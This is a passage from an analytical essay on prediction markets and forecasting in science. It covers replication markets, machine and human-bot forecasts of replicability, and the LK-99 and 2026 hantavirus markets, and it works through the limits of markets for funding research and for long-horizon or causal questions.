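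*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) covered papers that had not been peer reviewed. Researchers forecast whether claims from 100 early preprints, on topics such as social distancing and conspiracy beliefs, would replicate. Other teams completed 29 replications large enough to be informative, of which 19 succeeded. The organisers set each market's opening price from the paper's p-value, and these prices were on the right side of 50% for 76% of the claims tested. Closing prices were right for 69%, and the average survey answer for 72%. The differences amount to one or two claims, but there is no sign that traders improved on the p-value.

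Forecasters have done worse when the new study wasn't a close copy of an old one. The same paper cites a project with 22 tests of whether established theories applied in new settings, where markets and surveys were both right only half the time. It also cites a survey that asked experts whether replications of five mouse experiments, part of a cancer replication project, would find a significant effect. The experts had written an average of about 90 papers each, but they were right only 30% of the time, and none of the five replications found a significant effect. Five experiments are very few, but these results are a reason not to assume that a 73% success rate in social science carries over to other fields.

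### SCORE

The largest test came from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US military. Its founder, Adam Russell, wanted something like a credit score for scientific claims. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes open research, coordinated the replications. According to its *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the programme drew claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 social science journals between 2009 and 2018.

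*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 of these papers. By the usual criterion, 49% of the papers replicated. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The share of the variation that an effect explains is the square of its correlation, so it fell from about 6% to 1%.

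Replication Markets, one of two teams that collected human forecasts, assessed about 300 claims a month, first by survey and then by market. Only about 5% of the claims were going to be tested by replication, so the organisers needed a way to reward good survey answers without knowing the outcomes (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020, *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*). They used other participants' answers as a stand-in for the outcome, estimated how often this stand-in was wrong, and corrected the scores for those errors. Under this method, participants score best by stating what they believe.

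The other team, repliCATS, used structured discussion instead of bets. Each member of a small group read the paper and privately gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. The members then saw one another's estimates and reasons, discussed them, and privately answered again. The project's dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, includes 38 ways of combining the answers. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which five groups of five people assessed 25 claims. They put the groups' accuracy at 84%.

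### What 37 replications can show

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers but checks them against only 37 replications with large samples. Gordon (2021) wrote in *Estimating credibility of science claims* that COVID-19 restrictions had delayed SCORE's replications. The table shows the median result across the methods each team used to combine its forecasts, with the range in brackets. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen finding that replicated was ranked higher by the forecast than a randomly chosen finding that failed. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

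| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) |
| Accuracy | 73% (68–76%) | 68% (59–78%) |

The press release instead gives 76% and 78%, the success rates of each team's "best performing metric" and the top ends of the two accuracy ranges. (It appears to have swapped the teams, because it lists repliCATS first.) Nobody could have known in advance which method would perform best, so the medians are a better guide to what a future user should expect.

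Replication Markets forecast 27 of the 37 papers correctly (73%) and repliCATS 25 (68%), so the apparent advantage of markets over discussion is a difference of two papers. If the 37 are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about 57% to 85% for Replication Markets and 51% to 80% for repliCATS. If about half of the papers replicated, the 95% interval for an AUC of 0.76 is about 0.60 to 0.92. The forecasts are very probably better than guessing, but detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy between two methods would probably take several hundred replications.

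Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times that SCORE's experts were right about three-quarters of the time in a larger comparison of 132 replications, which would narrow the interval to about 67% to 82%. Mody and colleagues' abstract mentions only the 37, and the larger count may include replications with smaller samples.

These forecasts were not much more accurate than earlier ones. Charles Twardy, who led Replication Markets, had argued in a 2021 blog post, also titled *Predicting replicability*, that 80 to 90% accuracy should be possible. He pointed out that the early markets were one-off events in which traders got no feedback. SCORE's traders got none either, because their monthly rounds ran from mid-2019 to mid-2020, long before the delayed replications were finished.

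In August 2019, before assessing any individual claims, 226 forecasters estimated what share of SCORE's claims would replicate. Their average answer was 49%, the same as the eventual figure for papers. Earlier projects with similar results helped them, but their accuracy still suggests a simple correction for the optimism of the early markets, whose prices averaged 14 percentage points too high. Organisers can also ask forecasters for the overall replication rate, then lower the individual forecasts until their average matches it.

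### Machine forecasts

Software that predicted replication well could assess thousands of papers in a day. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019), Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues had already trained statistical models on four replication projects. SCORE funded three more ambitious systems, one of which filled a prediction market with bots. According to *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, the teams designed them to predict the human experts' judgements. The systems' scores had roughly the same spread as the experts' scores, but did not distinguish the findings that replicated from those that failed.

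The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition, the *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams received hundreds of past replication outcomes for training, and the text, effect size and p-value of each new claim where available. They could use any automated method, including language models. For the first two rounds, the organisers scored entries against SCORE outcomes that were still unpublished, so the systems couldn't look up the answers.

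The table uses each team's best entry and compares it with the Brier score of 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%.

| Round | Claims | Claims that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated among top-rated fifth | Replicated among bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points more than bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
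| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

Teams in the second round could train on the outcomes of the first. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that their median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66, and that the top models now matched or beat earlier attempts to predict these claims, depending on the comparison. The median is still below the 0.76 that people achieved in SCORE, but the human test covered only 37 papers and the two tests used different claims, so the gap is weak evidence that people predict better.

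In the third round, the claims came from a different project, on health behaviour. The systems still ranked them fairly well but overestimated their chances of replicating. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have learned to expect the higher success rates of earlier rounds. This kind of overconfidence can make forecasts score worse than answering 50% for every claim. If 46% of claims replicate, for example, answering 55% every time gives a Brier score of about 0.257, compared with 0.25 for answering 50%. Organisers can correct this error easily, but only after someone has replicated enough findings in the new field to estimate the right rate.

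### Markets with people and bots

In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let researchers trade alongside software agents. They trained the agents on 402 past replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics, authors and journal. Each agent specialised in buying either "will replicate" or "will not replicate" contracts on papers similar to one in the training data. In April 2023, 97 researchers from six fields joined 12-hour markets on 30 SCORE studies whose outcomes were not yet public.

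When the agents traded alone, all 30 final prices were between 61 and 76 cents. The agents had thus predicted that every study would replicate, and they were right about the 17 that did. When people joined them, the market was right about 16 of the 30. The researchers also ran markets with only people for the 15 studies in economics, sociology and psychology. On those studies, people alone were right 9 times, agents alone 8 and the two together 7.

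Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets generally matched or outperformed the agents, based on the average distance between price and outcome. That is true of their averages, but the published prices give Brier scores of about 0.246 for the mixed markets and 0.249 for the agents, neither much better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The agents did worst on psychology, even though they had been trained mostly on psychology studies.

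These agents predate recent language models, so the experiment provides little evidence about what current systems could do. It does show that adding people to a market doesn't necessarily improve it. Each agent had $500 to trade in a market, while each researcher taking part had $25, which limited how far the researchers could move a price they thought was wrong.

### Markets and peer review

Referees approved all of these published findings, and about half failed to replicate. This doesn't show that markets are better than peer review, because referees don't usually estimate the chance that a result will replicate, and none of these studies asked a paper's own referees to do so. Referees also judge whether the work is new, important and clearly explained.

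The markets also covered only accepted papers, apart from the pandemic preprints, so they can't show how much peer review improves the literature. Suppose that only 30% of the findings submitted to a journal would replicate, but 49% of those it publishes do. Its referees would have filtered out many unreliable findings, but no one could see this from the replication rate of published papers alone. The preprints replicated at a rate of 66%, but they weren't a representative sample, so that rate isn't a reliable estimate for submitted papers in general.

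A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. If the true correlation is 0.10, the median in SCORE's replications, a study with 200 participants has only about a 29% chance of finding a significant effect, while one with 1,000 has about an 89% chance. Traders can therefore profit from knowing the planned sample size without learning anything about whether the effect exists. In *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), Gelman shared the organisers' invitation but objected to labelling replications as successes or failures. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* questions the common inference from low replication rates that most published effects don't exist.

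A replication can count as a success even when the new effect is less than half the original size, which could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to pay for a policy. A price of 90 cents means that a significant effect is likely, but the published estimate could still be wrong. The Center for Open Science also found that whether a paper's result replicated was only modestly related to whether it survived other checks, such as a different analysis of the same data.

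The results show that academics, who made up about 80% of the people who completed Replication Markets' first survey, know things about papers that journals don't pass on to readers. This supports part of Hanson's criticism of academic publishing, but it doesn't show that financial incentives are the remedy, because structured discussion without bets had the same AUC as the market in SCORE. Asking people for a probability and averaging the answers seems to provide most of the benefit.

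Forecasters may not need much expertise. In the preprint study, the more experienced participants came from the population that editors recruit referees from. After discussion, they classified an average of 61% of the claims correctly, compared with 69% for undergraduates, though the two groups were about equal on a finer measure of accuracy. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, people without a doctorate in psychology were right about 59% of the time when given only a description of the study, and 67% when also told how strong the original evidence was. An editor could therefore probably get a useful forecast from a few careful readers, or make a rough one from the p-value.

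Replications are still necessary. They settled the bets, supplied the models' training data and showed that the traders were too optimistic. A forecast also leaves far more doubt than a large new study does. For example, if the market price is treated as the probability that an effect is real, a finding trading at 65 cents has a 65% chance of being real. If a replication would detect a real effect 90% of the time and give a false positive 2.5% of the time, a success raises that probability to about 99% and a failure lowers it to about 16%.

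Forecasters outside academia have been tested less. Since October 2022, Metaculus has hosted questions on replications of new psychology papers, under the title *Transparent Replications*. If enough of these questions resolve, the results could show whether people with strong forecasting records but no training in a field can judge its papers as well as the researchers who write them.

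## What forecasters take from science

A trader who bets on whether a study will replicate uses scientists' work in three ways. The original paper provides evidence about the outcome. Statisticians developed the concept of a statistically significant effect, which makes it possible to write the market's question. And a laboratory has to run the new experiment before anyone gets paid.

Forecasts on other scientific subjects also depend on science for evidence, concepts and resolution. If scientists stopped supplying evidence, such as papers, data, models and expert statements, people could still forecast, but they would have to rely on past frequencies and guesswork. People also need the right concepts to ask a question. In 1850, Londoners could have bet on the number of cholera deaths but not on whether a virus would mutate, because nobody had discovered viruses. Without a trusted measurement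 or ruling to resolve questions, nobody could settle bets or score forecasters, so forecasters couldn't build a track record.

Forecasts that rely on scientific institutions can still be useful, just as doctors who rely on laboratories can. But anyone who wants to replace those institutions needs to know which ones forecasters can't work without.

### LK-99

On 22 July 2023, a South Korean team posted two papers about LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. They claimed that it could carry current without resistance, as a superconductor does, at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to 127°C. Known superconductors worked at ordinary pressure only below about −123°C. The claim spread quickly on social media, and people began to bet on it.

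Hanson had imagined a market for a similar case, the 1989 press conference at which two chemists announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar. He thought betting odds would reduce the effect of such media events, because advocates would have to convince people willing to bet, rather than the average listener. He also expected trading specialists to correct the remaining biases.

| Date (2023) | Scientific news | Forecasts |
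|---|---|---|
| 26 July | Superconductivity researchers express doubts in the press | Metaculus opens a question on the first replication attempt |
| 31 July | An Indian group makes the compound but doesn't find the strong magnetic effect; a physicist in California publishes a calculation that seems to favour the claim | Prices jump after people promote the calculation online, then crash |
| 1 August | A Chinese group posts a video of a fleck of LK-99 partly levitating | One market briefly reaches 60% |
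| 2 August | Korean superconductivity researchers form a committee, which finds the evidence so far insufficient | – |
| 8 August | Chinese physicists blame an impurity for the drop in resistance | – |
| 11 August | A German group makes pure crystals, which are insulators | – |
| 16 August | *Nature* reports that LK-99 is not a superconductor | – |
| 28 August | – | Markets stand at 5 to 10% |

Traders needed specialists to interpret the evidence on LK-99. Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had calculated that electrons in the material might form "flat bands", which can contribute to superconductivity. In *My current LK99 questions*, a bettor asked how surprising this result would be if LK-99 were an ordinary material. A result four times as likely for a superconductor as for an ordinary material should raise a probability of 10% to about 31%. A physicist who had specialised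 in simulations replied that the calculation was very weak evidence, because many materials that superconduct only at around −253°C give similar results. If the result were only 1.2 times as likely for a superconductor, 10% would become about 12%. Griffin's paper was public, but few traders could tell which ratio was closer to the truth.

By 31 July, two large markets were within a point of each other. In Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*, Alexander took this as a sign that markets were working. Four weeks later, he had changed his mind, arguing in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) that the markets had followed media hype while the best physicists he knew had been very sceptical throughout. The two markets had probably agreed only because traders on both sites were reading the same posts.

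Accounts of the peak differ. Alexander says that Polymarket and Kalshi both reached the 40s to 50s, and that Manifold's play-money market was similar. A Manifold employee, commenting on The Intrinsic Perspective, wrote that its main market had been too high but had stayed well below 40%. The employee added that twice as many people had bet on "yes" as on "no", but each "no" bettor had staked about three times as much. Those figures are roughly consistent with a price of 40 cents, at which "no" bettors put up 60 cents of every dollar, or 1.5 times as much as "yes" bettors. With half as many people, each "no" bettor would stake three times as much. So informed traders did bet against the newcomers, but they didn't have enough money to outweigh them.

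Traders therefore lagged the specialists. Researchers were telling reporters about their doubts within days of the papers, while prices peaked around the beginning of August. The lag is hard to measure because a sceptical remark in an interview isn't a probability. Another commenter on The Intrinsic Perspective objected that many experts must have found the claim plausible, since laboratories across China were racing to test it. But researchers can sensibly spend a week testing a claim they give a 5% chance if it would be one of the great discoveries of the century. Some specialists also wavered. One experimental physicist told the bettor that a magnetic measurement in the Korean papers looked nearly impossible without superconductivity, then added that a calibration error could explain it.

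Experiments settled whether LK-99 was a superconductor. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S*, studied copper sulphide, a by-product of the recipe for LK-99. Its crystal structure changes at about 112°C, and its resistance falls sharply as it cools through that point, but not to zero. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) reports that a sample of LK-99 without copper sulphide conducted almost no electricity and behaved normally.

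The forecasters depended on these laboratories but hardly at all on journals. By 15 August, more than 15 well-known laboratories had published negative results online, and none of the replications had yet passed peer review. This supports Hanson's modest proposal, in which academics keep doing experiments and odds replace other ways of reporting what they believe. It gives less support to his hope that a market would resist a media frenzy. Alexander replies that he had promised only that markets would either be accurate or let people make easy money, and he made about $30. On Manifold, the largest bets against LK-99 came from people with strong forecasting records, so a reader who ignored the price and looked at who was betting would have done well.

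### Physicists wrote the rules

The markets also took their concepts from physics. Manifold's *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023) required a phase change, a resistivity below about 10⁻¹¹ ohm-centimetres, and the Meissner effect, in which a superconductor expels magnetic fields. The pure sample in *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* had a resistivity above 10¹¹ ohm-centimetres, at least 10²² times the limit.

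Most other results would have been less clear-cut. Traders asked what would happen if LK-99 contained thin superconducting threads inside an insulator, so that the whole sample never reached zero resistance. On 5 August the market's creator, who was not a specialist in these materials, rewrote the rules to allow for this. If the magnetic evidence was convincing but the resistance evidence was not, the creator would ask superconductivity experts. If they didn't answer, the creator might settle the market using Wikipedia. The outcome could then have depended on what physicists were willing to call a superconductor.

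Forecasting sites posted different questions about LK-99, a claimed superconductor. Polymarket's question required two independent replications by the end of 2023. The 417 people who answered Metaculus' *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023) gave it a 10% chance, much less than the market prices for any successful replication. Both estimates could have been reasonable. If LK-99 had a 25% chance of being a superconductor, and the first attempt had a 40% chance of succeeding if it was, the first attempt would have a 10% chance of confirming the claim.

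The outcome of a later question, Metaculus' *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery* (2023), did depend on peer review. According to the criteria copied in Manifold's question of the same title, only a peer-reviewed study by researchers at an independent institution could resolve it as "yes". The forecast ended at 0.1%, a number forecasters didn't need peer review to reach.

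### Betting on the World Health Organization

The hantavirus markets of 2026 depended almost entirely on the World Health Organization (WHO), which published the risk assessments that traders read and whose declaration would settle the contracts. According to Scientific American, traders cited WHO updates and case numbers in the comments. Researchers who model outbreaks also use hospital surveillance, viral genomes and school absences.

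The early prices were weak evidence of the pandemic risk. OutbreakWatch's *Why is the Polymarket hantavirus pandemic probability changing?* (2026) reports that Polymarket's contract opened at 3.5% on 4 May and spiked to 38% the next day, on news of deaths and person-to-person transmission. That peak is twice the 19% that Scientific American gave for early May. Orrery's *Hantavirus pandemic in 2026?* (2026) shows a price of 8% just after midnight on 7 May, up 2.4 points in a day. Subtracting that day's trading from the total in the same record leaves about $54,000 of trades before 6 May. A few worried people betting modest sums could have caused a spike in a market that small.

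OutbreakWatch attributes the fall to the WHO director-general's statement that the outbreak was not the next COVID. The statement may have helped, but Orrery's figures imply that the price was already below 6% early on 6 May. Traders had other reasons to sell, including the lack of cases outside the ship's passengers and their contacts. By 1 June the price was 5%, and on 24 June the WHO expected the outbreak to end on 2 July, according to Euronews' *Deadly Hantavirus outbreak should end on 2 July, WHO says* (2026).

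According to OutbreakWatch, the signals traders watched included reports of cases away from the ship and the six-week incubation period, which meant new cases could still appear until mid-June. The six-week figure, too, came from earlier research on the virus.

The contracts also used the WHO's categories. On 1 June, Polymarket priced a pandemic at 5% and Kalshi priced a "public-health emergency of international concern" at 7%. If the WHO would declare a pandemic only after declaring an emergency, these prices imply about a 70% chance that a declared emergency would become a pandemic. But the WHO has declared emergencies over polio, Zika and mpox without calling any of them a pandemic, so at least one price must have been well off.

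Besides the poor return on tied-up money, such prices may stay above 1% because some people buy "yes" as insurance, as traders on Manifold suggested. Someone whose business would suffer in a pandemic might sensibly pay 5 cents for a contract that they think has a 1% chance of paying a dollar. The price then partly measures how much people want protection.

The WHO's ruling decides who gets paid, so the price is a forecast of what the WHO will do by a deadline. A contract on a pandemic in 2019 would have resolved as "no", although the COVID-19 virus was already spreading in Wuhan that December. Kalshi also excludes the people who know most about the WHO's intentions, because it bars employees of the source agency from trading, according to Solflare's *Will WHO declare Hantavirus a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2026).

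Exchanges are adding more contracts of this kind. EconoTimes' *Kalshi and Polymarket Add U.S. Measles Contracts as Health Markets Expand* (2026) reports that by November 2026, both exchanges offered bets on US measles counts and Kalshi was piloting contracts on late-stage drug trials and Food and Drug Administration decisions. Settling these bets requires somebody to count cases, run a trial or review a drug. Contracts on the hottest year likewise depend on temperature measurements, and betting on those measurements gives people a reason to tamper with thermometers.

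### Why trading can't pay for most research

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that in any market where information costs money, prices can't reflect everything anyone could find out. If they did, a trader who paid for research would earn no more than one who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay for research. But without research, prices couldn't reflect its findings, and doing it would become profitable again. The market can settle only where prices are wrong by enough to cover the cost of finding out more.

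IFP likewise argues that traders won't trade unless they expect to earn something, so prices should be off by roughly a decent rate of return. The size of the error depends on what the information costs. Suppose a trader spends $500 worth of time reading the technical papers on a question and can buy 10,000 contracts before the price moves. The price has to be wrong by at least 5 cents for the reading to be worthwhile. With the same 5-cent error, someone who spent $500,000 on an experiment would have to buy 10 million contracts to break even.

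Markets should therefore be good at collecting existing information and poor at paying for new experiments. Most real markets are far too small to fund them. Schwarz, in Asterisk, counted 2,821 contracts on risks such as military strikes, bank failures and measles outbreaks, with a median trading volume of $82,000. If a $500,000 trial answered one of these questions, and its organisers won every dollar traded in a market of median volume, they would still lose $418,000.

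Hanson's answer is a subsidised market, and his market maker makes it possible to calculate the subsidy. Someone who learns the answer for certain when the price is p expects to earn

b × [p ln(1/p) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − p))].

At a price of 50 cents, the bracketed term is 0.69, so b has to be about $721,000 for the trial to break even. The sponsor then loses b ln 2, or $500,000, which is the cost of the trial. The subsidy therefore costs the sponsor as much as a grant for the trial would, though the sponsor doesn't have to pick the researchers.

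Most studies would need a larger subsidy because they leave some doubt. If the trial only moved a reasonable person from 50% to either 90% or 10%, b would have to be about $1.36 million. The sponsor could lose $942,000, of which about $500,000 would go to the trial's organisers on average. The other $442,000 would go to whoever traded on later evidence, unless the sponsor stopped trading first.

A subsidy also doesn't ensure that the money reaches the people who did the research. If a university posts a result online before trading on it, the fastest reader can collect the profit. Roughly this happened with LK-99. The laboratories published their results for free, while the largest winner on Manifold's main market was a Manifold employee, who made a profit worth about $2,000. Researchers can avoid this by trading before they publish, but that brings back Thicke's worry about secrecy.

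None of this is a problem while governments and universities fund research for other reasons. Traders who read a paper don't use it up, and LK-99 shows that scientists will test an exciting claim within days without help from bettors. The argument is strongest against replacing grants with markets, especially for expensive studies that few people want to bet on.

### What forecasters add

The best-known case of forecasters getting ahead of officials is the anonymous Metaculus user's early warning about COVID-19. Schwarz writes in Asterisk that he learned about the virus from Metaculus in February 2020 and cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded. (He later became the site's chief technology officer.)

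These are real successes, but one user's warning isn't a forecast by the crowd, and a site with thousands of users will probably contain an early warning of almost anything. Judging the warning's value would require counting the false alarms too. The warning also came after doctors in China had noticed the disease and virologists had identified it. The user's contribution was a willingness to draw an alarming conclusion from public reports.

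Schwarz thinks today's markets monitor known risks but don't detect new ones, because a story has to be big before enough people bet on it. Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets averaged only $8,000 in trades. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December 2021, and they did. Events given a 3% chance should happen about once in 33 times, so a single miss proves little, but Schwarz mentions several other large misses.

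Forecasters can also combine knowledge from different fields. IFP notes that good forecasters read both statistical models and experts' statements, and that better models lead to better human forecasts. In the discussion under *My current LK99 questions*, an experimental physicist explained how badly connected wires can imitate a loss of resistance, and the simulation specialist discussed Griffin's calculation. A solid-state chemist guessed that about 1% of the sample was some other substance with strange properties, which is close to what the laboratories found. The bettor had planned to calculate a probability but gave up because the key quantities were too uncertain. Still, the questions prompted specialists from several fields to assess the strength of each piece of evidence, which a journal article about one experiment rarely does.

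Another advantage, IFP suggests, is that forecasters can say things officials won't. An expert may stay silent because of professional obligations or fear for their reputation, and an agency that funds science has a reason to sound optimistic about the projects it chose. A public forecast can also help when many people privately agree but nobody wants to speak first. Such reluctance is a plausible explanation for some of the early complacency about COVID-19, but it doesn't fit LK-99, where specialists expressed their doubts openly and traders ignored them. With hantavirus, traders were free to disagree with the WHO, but most had little information that the WHO didn't have.

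### Measuring the dependence

A few experiments have made small changes to the information forecasters see. Laypeople were better at predicting whether studies would replicate when they were told how strong the original evidence was, and ForecastBench's baseline AI models improved when they saw the market price. The first experiment measures the value of one statistical summary, and the second measures the value of other people's forecasts. Neither shows how well forecasters would do without scientists' work.

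A better experiment would randomly assign forecasters to four groups and give each group different information about the same questions. The first group would get only the question and past frequencies. The second would also get news reports, with anything that came from a scientist removed. The third would also get the papers, data and model outputs, and the fourth would also get experts' reasoning and probabilities. If the Brier score was 0.25 for the first group, 0.22 for the second and 0.15 for the fourth, then scientists' work would account for 0.07 of the total improvement of 0.10, or 70%.

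Detecting a difference of 0.05 between two groups would take about 70 questions, if the gap in their scores varied as much from question to question as in the earlier example about intelligence analysts. A difference of 0.02 would take more than 400. Keeping people from looking things up is harder. Researchers could use unpublished results, as replication markets do, or ask experts to write assessments and withhold a random half of them until the forecasts are in.

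The experiment would be much easier to run with AI forecasters, because researchers can run the same system many times with different documents, while a person can't forget a paper they have read. But AI systems have learned a lot of science in training, just as people have at school. The experiment would therefore measure how much forecasts depend on recent research, and would probably underestimate how much they depend on science as a whole.

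The reverse experiment, in which some scientists see the crowd's forecast before giving their own, would also be worth running. If this improved their forecasts as much as reading the scientists' forecasts improved the crowd's, the claim that forecasters only repackage science would be hard to defend.

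## Questions that settle late or never

Two of Thicke's objections were that markets work badly on long-term questions and that a contract has to be about something measurable, which may not be what people want to know. The arithmetic mostly supports the first objection.

### Thirty years without interest

Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 60% chance, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents and settles in 30 years. By the trader's estimate, the contract pays 60 cents on average, a gain of 20%. If the exchange pays no interest on the stake, that is about 0.6% a year. In a savings account at 5%, the 50 cents would grow to $2.16 over those 30 years.

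Buying the contract would earn more than the savings account only if the price were below 14 cents, and betting against the event would do so only if the price were above 91 cents. The trader therefore has no reason to correct any price in between.

| Years until settlement | Trader buys only below | Trader bets against only above | Gap in beliefs that two people need to trade |
|---|---|---|---|
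| 1 | 57 cents | 62 cents | 5 points |
| 5 | 47 cents | 69 cents | 28 points |
| 10 | 37 cents | 75 cents | 63 points |
| 30 | 14 cents | 91 cents | Impossible |

The last column accounts for the interest that both sides of a bet give up. For two people to both expect a gain from holding their contracts for T years, their probabilities have to differ by at least 1.05^T − 1. After about 14 years, the required difference exceeds 100 percentage points, so even people certain of opposite answers would do better to keep their money in the bank. They might still bet for fun or to make a point.

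### Interest and resale

An exchange can remove much of the problem by investing the stakes. At 5%, the dollar behind each contract grows to $4.32 in 30 years, and the winner gets all of it. The trader now expects 60% of that, or $2.59, which is a return of 5.6% a year and more than the $2.16 from the savings account.

That is still a poor bet compared with a shorter one. The same 10-cent error in a contract that settles next year offers a 26% return, and the trader then has the money back. If the exchange also has a 2% chance each year of collapsing with its customers' money, it has only a 55% chance of lasting 30 years. The trader's expected payout then falls to about $1.41, which is again less than the savings account would pay.

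Traders can also sell before the contract settles. Hanson imagined that an official body of geologists would judge Wegener's bets after a century, and that Wegener or his children would sell long before then. If the family had bought at 20 cents in 1915 and sold at 90 cents in 1965, they would have earned about 3% a year. Resale works much better when stakes earn interest. Otherwise the next buyer, who also has to wait or find another buyer, won't pay 60 cents for a 60% chance either.

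Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes a chain of five-year markets on whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100. Each market settles at the price in the next one, and only the last settles on the real answer. Traders could bet on which range the next price will fall in, so someone who knows that the right price is 52 cents rather than 50 could make a large profit instead of 4%. But they profit only if other traders come to agree within five years. Wegener's supporters, for example, would have won little or nothing by betting on continental drift in any such market that ended before the 1960s.

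Paying interest on forecasters' stakes doesn't help with questions about global catastrophes. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check, and points out that experts won't care about a payment due after a global disaster. Someone who expects to collect only if the world survives makes the most money by forecasting no risk at all.

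### Accuracy over months and decades

Most of the evidence on how accuracy varies with horizon covers forecasts made months ahead. More than a month before settlement, a price of 70 cents in Le's data from Kalshi corresponded to a probability of about 75%. The interest traders forgo by tying up their money probably explains only part of this error, because at 5% a year it would take about 17 months to reduce a 75-cent price to 70 cents. Other forecasters are also less accurate at longer horizons. About 150 days ahead, Kalshi's error on interest rates was similar to that of professional forecasters.

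Hardly anyone has scored forecasts over decades. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it plans to compare the accuracy of participants in its 2022 tournament on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that better methods may improve only forecasts that look one to five years ahead, though they think even that would be very valuable.

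Thicke is therefore right about markets as they usually work. But his objection is partly about how exchanges handle money, which they could change, and nobody has shown that experts forecast the distant future any better than markets do.

### When a contract and a claim come apart

Suppose greenhouse gases are warming the earth's surface by 0.2°C a decade, and someone turns this claim into a contract that pays if 2031 is warmer than 2026. Warming should add 0.1°C over those five years, but El Niño and other natural swings typically move a single year about 0.1°C above or below the trend. If El Niño has pushed 2026 0.15°C above the trend, 2031 has only about a 31% chance of being warmer, so the contract probably won't pay even though the claim is true.

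A price of 31 cents would be a very good forecast of how the contract settles, but it would say little about whether the planet is warming. The outcome would also be weak evidence, because the contract would settle as "no" about 69% of the time with warming and 93% of the time without it. Someone who was 90% sure of the warming should therefore drop only to 87% after a "no".

Contracts that match a scientific claim more closely often take longer to settle. One comparing the average for 2031–2040 with the average for 2021–2030 would be much better because natural swings would mostly cancel out, and if the claim was true, the contract would almost never settle the wrong way. But it couldn't settle until early 2041, about 14 years after the end of 2026, and a wait of roughly that length rules out betting altogether because of the interest bettors would lose on their stakes.

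Some theories are even harder to turn into contracts. In 1915, a contract on whether surveyors would measure Europe and America moving apart by 1950 would have been a reasonable test of continental drift. It would probably have settled as "no", because continents move only a few centimetres a year. A panel of geologists in 1950 might well have rejected the theory too. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, notes that a market with no recognised winner doesn't settle at all. *Collective intelligence in science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) describes a "vicious circle" in which a market can pay experts for helping to test a hypothesis only after somebody has conclusively proved or disproved it.

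### Why a conditional price isn't an effect

Questions about causes seem to require conditional markets, where people bet on what will happen if someone takes a certain action and get their stakes back if nobody does.

But in the earlier example of school closures, perfect forecasters predicted 6,000 more deaths with closures than without. That gap is the 8,000 extra deaths that a severe outbreak causes if schools stay open, minus the 2,000 lives that closures save in a severe outbreak. Market prices would show only the net figure. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when many people are dying.

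A lottery would remove this problem. Suppose the government promised a 1-in-20 chance of deciding by coin toss, and refunded all bets otherwise. Traders would then have to forecast the effect of closing schools, since the coin toss would not depend on the outbreak. But they would face a 95% chance of a refund, and a government willing to randomize school closures could often run a proper trial instead.

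Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to imagine that a government adopts a policy immediately, with everything else unchanged, and to compare the result with a baseline forecast. The baseline must be chosen carefully, because an ordinary forecast already allows for the chance that the policy is adopted. If a mandate would save 30,000 lives but has a 40% chance of happening anyway, comparing it with an ordinary forecast of deaths would show a saving of only 18,000. A bigger problem is that nobody will ever observe both outcomes, so the organisers need a way to reward good answers without knowing the true difference.

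### Predicting the other team

In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide good forecasters into separate teams and pay each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to aim for accuracy, their best strategy is to do the same.

Other strategies can be just as stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If one forecaster always does the work and the others know it, only the 500 million answer remains stable. The method therefore depends on recruiting people with good records and a reputation for effort.

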